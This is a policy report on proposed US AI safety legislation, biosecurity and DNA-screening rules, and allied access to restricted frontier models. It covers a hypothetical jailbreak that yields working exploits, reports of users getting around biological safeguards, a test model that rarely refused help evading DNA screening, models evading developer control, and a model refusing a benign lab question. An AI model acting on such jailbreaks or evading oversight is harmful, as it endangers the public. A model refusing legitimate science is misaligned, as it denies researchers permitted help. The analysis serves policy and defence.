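Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained and published it on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials would have to prove the risk to a court.

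Under the draft, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab. Labs could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. This would prevent outright bribes, but evaluators might still favor a lab in the hope of being hired again. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That depends on what happens to the government's existing powers. The export letter that removed Fable 5 from sale was fast and broad, but its legal basis was doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency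 able to stop a model. If so, the bill would replace that broad power with a narrow but clearly lawful one. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Amodei asked for more than Anthropic's October draft in the November essay that disclosed the company's release pause. The essay outlines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The outline is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the October draft because it would allow intervention during development rather than when disaster was close.

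| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Advanced models before release | Frontier models before internal or public use | Frontier models | The most powerful systems | Frontier models |
| **Who assesses** | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers | Homeland Security Secretary, with advice | Registered private evaluators |
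| **What allows a block** | No approval yet | Unacceptable danger | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Ability to cause catastrophic harm | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty limit |
| **Who must make the case** | Developer | Developer on standards; government on emergency orders | Government | Government | Government, in court |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | — | Some would not |
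| **Status** | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft | July version introduced; revision released 19 November | Introduced 23 July | Not introduced |

The proposals are much vaguer about how a block would end. A refusal under MONITOR would presumably last until the developer got approval. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, but Transformer's comparison gives no time limit for an emergency order. A time limit would help the law survive a free speech challenge.

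### A serious jailbreak on a Friday evening

Suppose a company has been selling a model to the public for a month. On a Friday evening, a researcher shows officials a simple trick that bypasses the model's filters and makes it write working exploits. The company says the problem is minor and wants to keep selling the model while it builds a new filter.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to halt the model that night. Jacobs describes this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Evaluators already working inside the company could repeat the jailbreak within hours and check whether weaker models could do the same, which would have settled much of the argument over Fable 5 in June. The order could cover every user, since the danger does not depend on nationality.

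The emergency power would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other provisions would wait 18 months. If a jailbreak occurred during that period, the Secretary might have full power to halt a model but no evaluators in place. The decision would then rest on the researcher's report, the company's reply and whatever tests CAISI or the NSA could run on short notice, much as it did in June.

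**Under the AI Kill Switch Act**, the Homeland Security Secretary would decide after consulting two other officials, which could be done by telephone on Friday night. The company would already have the means to obey. The Secretary could order a slowdown, which might be enough to prevent large-scale attacks while leaving some service for defenders. The Secretary would need evidence that the system could cause catastrophic harm. This test concerns a model's capabilities, so a very capable model might meet it even if nobody was about to misuse it. The jailbreak would strengthen the case by showing that the filters no longer prevented misuse.

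Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a judge to issue an order. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, so the court might not add much delay.

The harder part for officials would be proving that more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was both foreseeable and imminent. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would almost certainly fail this test if Anthropic was right that much weaker models could produce the same results. Even a far worse jailbreak might fail on imminence, because officials would rarely know who had learned it or what they planned to do with it, and might identify an attacker only after the exploit had been built.

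A regulator might approve a model before release after careful tests that miss a way to misuse it. A licensing law therefore also needs a way to suspend an approval, with its own standard of evidence and deadline.

The fast designs rely on one official's judgement, while the slow one could leave a dangerous model on sale for most of a week. Congress could combine them by letting an official halt a model for, say, seven days on written evidence. The order would then lapse unless a judge extended it. The company would lose a week of sales to a mistaken order, compared with eighteen days for Fable 5.

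### Objections and the sponsors' replies

One objection to a strict law is that it would protect large AI companies from smaller rivals. FRONTIER's sponsors reply that the bill leaves most small firms alone. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and reports his claim that the bill targets only a handful of companies. This answers the concern about cost well, but it also creates a gap, because a small company might use distillation to build a capable hacking model cheaply and stay in a lower tier.

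Companies can also capture regulation while the law is being drafted. Anthropic's bill would have Congress set the conditions under which officials may stop Anthropic's own products. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says of companies in general that "no industry gets to police itself". But every workable bill will depend on technical advice from a few companies, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors say they are still collecting comments.

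On delay, Rep. Jay Obernolte says in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that oversight must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". Maloy says developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Delay is a more serious problem for MONITOR than for the other bills, since a slow regulator could keep a harmless model off the market without ever making a decision. Treating silence after a fixed period as approval would prevent this, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the regulator was overloaded.

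The objection about political abuse is the hardest to answer. The SAFE AI Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, the same official who took Fable 5 off the market with a letter that gave no reasons. Jacobs calls the authority "targeted", but that describes how the sponsors expect an honest official to use it. Congress would do better to write the limits into the bill. Anthropic's draft has the best protection against abuse because a judge would decide before the block began, although Anthropic also has the most to gain from that protection.

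The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did not address a problem for open-weight developers when they announced their outline. Testing before release could work for an open model, but a kill switch could not shut down copies that other people have downloaded. A duty to keep all covered systems under control would therefore, in practice, ban publishing their weights unless the law made an exception. None of these bills could stop a company such as Moonshot from publishing a model in China.

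### State law

Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws, has divided supporters of AI regulation for most of the year. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

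The July version of FRONTIER was narrower but would still have set one national standard for catastrophic risk. Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum and lets states set stricter rules, as do the SAFE AI Act and MONITOR. Obernolte, who argued in July against a patchwork of state rules, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

States may act first. In November, a report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and limit AI that improves itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most leading American AI companies are based in California, so a state shutdown order could affect users everywhere.

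### Prospects in Congress

Senators spent the autumn negotiating a separate bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that it might appear within a week. The negotiators, who included Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. They also wanted to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) judged that a deal was a long way off and described a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and January.

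Every pending bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including MONITOR, introduced a month earlier. The SAFE AI Act will not lapse because its sponsors have not introduced it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. Schiff and Trahan will both be in the majority.

Bills to license or block models will probably still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump promised in September not to support "guardrails" on AI development. Of the three bills Transformer compares, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

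A kill switch has wider Republican support. Besides Moran, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce until January, backs one for models that "go rogue". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a kill-switch bill in September, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress may therefore create an emergency power to shut models down before it creates any system for testing them. Officials could then shut a model down, but would be no better able than they were in June to tell whether they should.

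Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, have proposed a bill that would leave the decision to the companies. It would let competitors share information and coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, as long as they gave written notice first, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The sponsors modelled it on a law that has let companies share information about cyber threats for a decade. The bill would reduce the antitrust risk of agreeing to hold back a release. Its wording covers deployment, so an agreement to slow training might still be illegal, and a company that preferred to release its model could ignore the arrangement.

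## Access to biological and chemical capabilities

Executive Order 14409 covers only a model's hacking skill. A model that was poor at finding software flaws but could help someone make a dangerous virus would fall below the NSA's threshold, so the order's preview process would not apply to it. Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI in biology either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The government's firmest controls are on physical materials, namely pathogens, certain chemicals and made-to-order DNA.

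### Slow defences and physical materials

A few weeks' head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software, where they can use the time to patch vulnerabilities. Protecting a population against a new virus requires vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment, all of which take a long time to prepare. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) calls perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible.

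A restriction on a biological capability would therefore have to last much longer than one on a hacking capability, which is hard to arrange when open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that the standard for releasing one might have to be prohibitively high.

Defenders have one advantage against biological attacks that they lack against software exploits. An exploit works as soon as someone runs it, but someone has to physically make a biological design before it can do harm, and it may not work even then. Making it takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can restrict at least the first two.

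A security firm can show that it has found flaws before, but a biologist who asks how a virus enters cells may have no comparable record. That biologist might work at a university, a hospital or a drug company, often with colleagues abroad. In September, Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service notes that these people were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm.

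### How much AI helps in the laboratory

The largest public trial of this question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

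Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759), but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chances of success.

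Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

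Anthropic's later judgements are less reassuring. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

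These judgements don't contradict the trial, which tested models that are now more than a year old. A company also has to consider users with more training than the average undergraduate. It may reasonably add safeguards before anyone has shown that the model helps people succeed in a laboratory.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens and chemicals

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run. The programme covers several dozen pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond it.

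To register, a laboratory lists the agents it will hold and the rooms where it will keep them, and names an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks whether anyone who will have access is legally barred, for example because of a felony conviction or a dishonourable discharge from the military. Government inspectors visit before the laboratory is approved and return periodically. A laboratory also needs permission to send a listed agent to another laboratory, which must also be registered.

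Background checks do not always prevent misuse by insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. For the most dangerous agents, institutions must now also assess whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them.

A fixed list of agents also doesn't cover new ones. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a separate federal policy on risky research used to depend on a limited list of pathogens, but since 28 July it has depended on what the research could lead to. It covers plans to make certain dangerous agents designed on a computer. Purely computational work, including building a model that could design such agents, is still allowed unless it involves an entity of concern, such as one from a country of concern.

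The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts weapons agents and their ingredients into three schedules, with the strictest rules for chemicals that have little or no peaceful use. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-design software had proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, many predicted to be as toxic as known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, but its declarations and inspections depend mainly on the schedules.

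### Screening DNA orders

Someone who cannot get a sample of a virus might try to build it from synthetic DNA. Suppliers can make this harder by comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

The US government first recommended screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids as a voluntary practice in 2010. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 order by President Trump canceled that requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its own deadline.

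Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the suppliers' duties. They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

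A researcher who violates the requirements can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the requirements do not take full effect until October 2027, and as of late November the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was still advising institutions on how to prepare for the purchasing deadlines.

The largest gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms that scientists made to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could divide an order among several suppliers to avoid detection. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one way to make a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the policy was real progress but was unsure that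 NIST would get the money to carry it out.

The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers because honest buyers need it, but a privately funded attacker can also use it to work out which other suppliers to try. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want to keep bad actors from easily identifying lax suppliers. Their targets for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

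A law that covered every supplier would largely remove this conflict. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into one that covers all sales, including those to foreign customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that an American law could also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their access to the US market.

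### What could be copied for AI models

The DNA policy's division of work would suit AI well. NIST will write the standard and try to defeat the screening systems, while companies handle the orders. CAISI is part of NIST, so the government could verify AI companies' filters on biological questions in a similar way.

Outside testing has found at least one weakness. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports no distinct step change in biological ability. However, an early version with its external filters off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the early version lacked a second barrier in case the filters failed.

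Government background checks would also be useful, since an AI company can verify a passport but cannot search FBI records. A federal clearance that every AI company accepted would save scientists from applying to each one separately. A clearance would work less well for foreign scientists, about whom the FBI may know little.

The record-keeping rule for DNA suppliers would be easy to apply to AI companies. Suppliers must keep records of orders for eight years, whereas Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days. A biological project can last much longer than a month, so keeping records of high-risk requests for longer would help investigators. Scientists might reasonably object, because those records could reveal unpublished work.

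Physical custody is the part of laboratory controls that does not carry over to AI, because a company cannot lock up an answer that a user has copied. Users can also split a project among several AI companies, as buyers can split a DNA order among suppliers, and a company that sees only its share may not recognise the danger.

### Vetted access for scientists

OpenAI already restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model that helps with biology and drug discovery. It launched the model on 16 April for selected business customers, who had to be working to improve human health, conducting legitimate research and maintaining strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced access for eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September.

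OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that only approved users within an organisation may use the model, and that buying a subscription does not give access. The company added sponsored access for academic laboratories in October. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the company's separate programme for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

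Anthropic's subsidised plan for scientists relies more on the head of the laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution can add other researchers once verified. That seems sufficient for a subsidy, but it would be weak vetting for access to dangerous capabilities. Under the select agent rules, the head of a laboratory cannot simply vouch for everyone else.

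Vetting also cannot help scientists when public models refuse to answer their ordinary questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 expert-written prompts in three tiers: topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. One Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37 per cent to 57 per cent in early November.

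Strict filters may push legitimate researchers towards models that nobody monitors. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Four open-weight models answered it, and an expert scored the best answers at 85 per cent. This was one question with one grader, so the result may not be typical.

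### Restricting models and data

Specialised biology models work with genetic sequences or protein structures rather than conversation. Filtering requests to these models is harder because it is difficult to infer a user's purpose from a genetic sequence. Developers can instead leave hazardous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, by excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on human viruses.

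That result suggests that control over a model's training data is fragile if anyone can download both the model and the missing data. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. Under a graded system, most data would stay open and only vetted researchers could use the most hazardous data, such as measurements of which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily.

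Grading data by hazard would work best before laboratories publish them, since nobody can recall files already on thousands of computers. It would slow some vaccine research, because the restricted measurements can also help scientists prepare for a dangerous variant. Someone would have to decide which data are too hazardous to share, often before their medical value is clear.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A DNA supplier could then recognise designs from tools that add the watermark. This might help with new sequences that resemble nothing on a screening list, but an attacker could use a tool that adds no watermark.

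## Access for allies and the policies of other governments

American companies hold most of the strongest AI models, but the systems those models could attack are all over the world. A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Osaka use much the same operating systems and browsers as their American counterparts, so they also get the fix when Microsoft patches a flaw in Windows. But Microsoft cannot scan the payment software that the Osaka bank wrote. The bank's own staff need the model for that, and whether they get it is up to an American company and, since the spring, partly up to the American government.

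### The scramble for Mythos

Large American banks had Mythos Preview first, and banks elsewhere soon asked for it. By 16 April, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic planned to give it to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that European banks would follow soon. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment companies such as Razorpay and Pine Labs also pressed for early access.

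Central bankers disagreed about how much this mattered. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Frank Elderson, a senior banking supervisor at the European Central Bank, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*). Elderson had a good point, because a bank can install existing patches and tighten its logins without Mythos.

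Japan's three largest banks asked the US government for access to Anthropic's Mythos model when they met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May. The American side signalled that it would "positively consider" the request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). This suggests that American officials were already helping to choose foreign users for the company's model three weeks before Executive Order 14409. On 2 June, Japan's finance minister said that the government and several financial institutions were among the roughly 150 new recipients (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026)).

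The new group also included organisations in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven EU countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. All these countries are on friendly terms with the United States. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

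Allies also had to compete for computing power, so even a trustworthy foreign bank could have to wait for access. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in April an American official gave two reasons for opposing a wider release: the risk of misuse, and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies.

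| Recipient outside the US | Model | Access in 2026 | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | April | Testing, by agreement |
| Japanese government and several financial institutions | Mythos Preview | June | Anthropic's security requirements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 | By July | Testing, by agreement |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | September | Defensive use only |
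| None at launch | Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | US organisations only |

Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, through Anthropic's verification programmes, according to the software directory TrustList (*Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It is unclear how many foreign applicants have gained access.

### What the June shutdown did abroad

The export controls of 12 June cut off access to Mythos 5 for everyone, including allied cyber defenders. Approved American organisations were the first to regain it. The controls did not name Mythos Preview, so some foreign partners may have kept access to that older model.

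Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) slightly overstates the case in describing the European Union as losing access to Mythos days after getting it, as did early reports that ENISA already had access. Anthropic had offered access, but the two sides were still negotiating how ENISA could use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. The shutdown probably caused some of that delay, but the talks over terms had also been slow.

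The episode gave supporters of national AI models an example to cite. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. The analysis points to the European Commission's technological sovereignty package, which includes an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

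The shutdown probably strengthened these plans more than it created them, since a package of EU proposals takes many months to write and Latin America's Latam-GPT dates from February. A national model would protect its users only if it were good enough at finding flaws, and building one that good requires computing power and staff that most countries lack.

Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard against losing access, since the US government cannot switch off a copy running in Singapore. Many of the best are Chinese. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) and an article in War on the Rocks both predict that unreliable access to American AI will push other countries towards Chinese AI. This is plausible, though the shift had already begun. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, which RUSI describes as the most downloaded model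 family on the hosting site Hugging Face.

Foreign customers could also ask for contracts that better protect their access. Microsoft has promised its European customers to go to court if a government orders it to suspend services in Europe. A similar promise from an AI company would have done little for customers in June, because the controls ended before any judge had ruled on them. A promise of continued access to an older model might be more useful, unless the government's order also covered that model.

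### The United Kingdom: access by agreement

No British law requires an AI company to show the government a new model, so AISI relies on voluntary agreements, which have sometimes given it very good access. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal data on its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Early access gives the company time to fix weak safeguards before launch.

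The arrangement continued despite the export controls. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July. Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. According to the Financial Times, this had never happened before with a major model (cited in The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

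The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

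This purpose is a poor reason to exclude a testing institute. AISI wants to measure the model, not attack American networks, and its findings can help the company fix flaws that threaten Americans too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. But giving AISI an early copy creates one more place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, so the US government could reasonably ask AISI for strict security.

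On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

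The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and he wants compulsory testing. A British law could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but it would not help much if the company sold only to Americans, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far preferred to build support abroad. On 30 November, he offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). One of the compact's four principles is independent checking of how developers manage risk. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the labs (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). If other governments come to rely on AISI's tests,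 Washington would offend more than one ally by blocking the tests.

### Does the US framework restrict sharing?

The White House's unpublished framework for previews leaves open whether a participating company may share its models with foreign governments, as Conner pointed out in October.

Executive Order 14409 provides for the US government to see a covered model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". If AISI counts as one of those partners, the order already places it after the US government, and the September request would have applied that sequence. But the order does not define a trusted partner or mention foreign governments.

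The official who defended the September request called it "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a general rule rather than a measure aimed at Anthropic. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which does not fit a complete ban on sharing unreleased models. Both facts would fit a rule that US agencies test first, if those agencies had already finished testing Astra.

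The administration therefore most likely had a US-first policy in September, whether or not it was in the framework. The October reports say that Britain may again have early access, but not whether AISI can begin while American agencies are still testing, or whether Germany or Japan could get the same permission. The White House could answer these questions publicly in a few sentences without revealing anything about its classified test.

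### The European Union: power over its own market

The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

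The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, and require access to do so. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

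RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified American threshold. A company can read the EU's rules and challenge a decision in court. But the act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. It also generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the European market, so the office would struggle to demand the early access that AISI gets by agreement.

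ENISA is not the AI Office, and it got Mythos 5 through negotiation, so its access was not a clear test of the act. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless presents it as one of the first examples of the system at work. The Commission had warned in the spring that it would use its August powers to get access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. That warning and a letter from 30 members of the European Parliament may have helped. But OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra within about a week of its release, which suggests the company's attitude matters a great deal.

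The AI Act's main penalty is also badly suited to getting European defenders access to models. The Commission can force a company to take a model off the European market, but a bank in Milan that wants Mythos needs the company to offer it there. A company that finds the rules too burdensome might leave Europe out of an early release. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, so it will have to choose carefully which models to examine.

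The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. This could make it easier for Anthropic to accept European testers, since disagreements over secure access contributed to ENISA's delay.

EU export law might apply to model weights made in Europe. The 2021 dual-use regulation covers software and technology, and treats making them available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. But its control list had no entry for model weights after the 2025 update, which added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. A member state can still require a licence for an unlisted item in some cases, such as when the item is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. It can also add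 its own controls for public security. France could in principle restrict exports of unpublished weights held by Mistral, a Paris company. The regulation exempts software in the public domain, which would normally include weights that anyone can download.

### China: approval at home, openness abroad

China requires something close to a licence for public chatbots. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company offering a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The assessment mainly covers content, including political content, and has no published threshold for hacking ability. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly stop a company from publishing model weights for users abroad.

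A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 warns about the risks of open models and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, but it is guidance rather than law.

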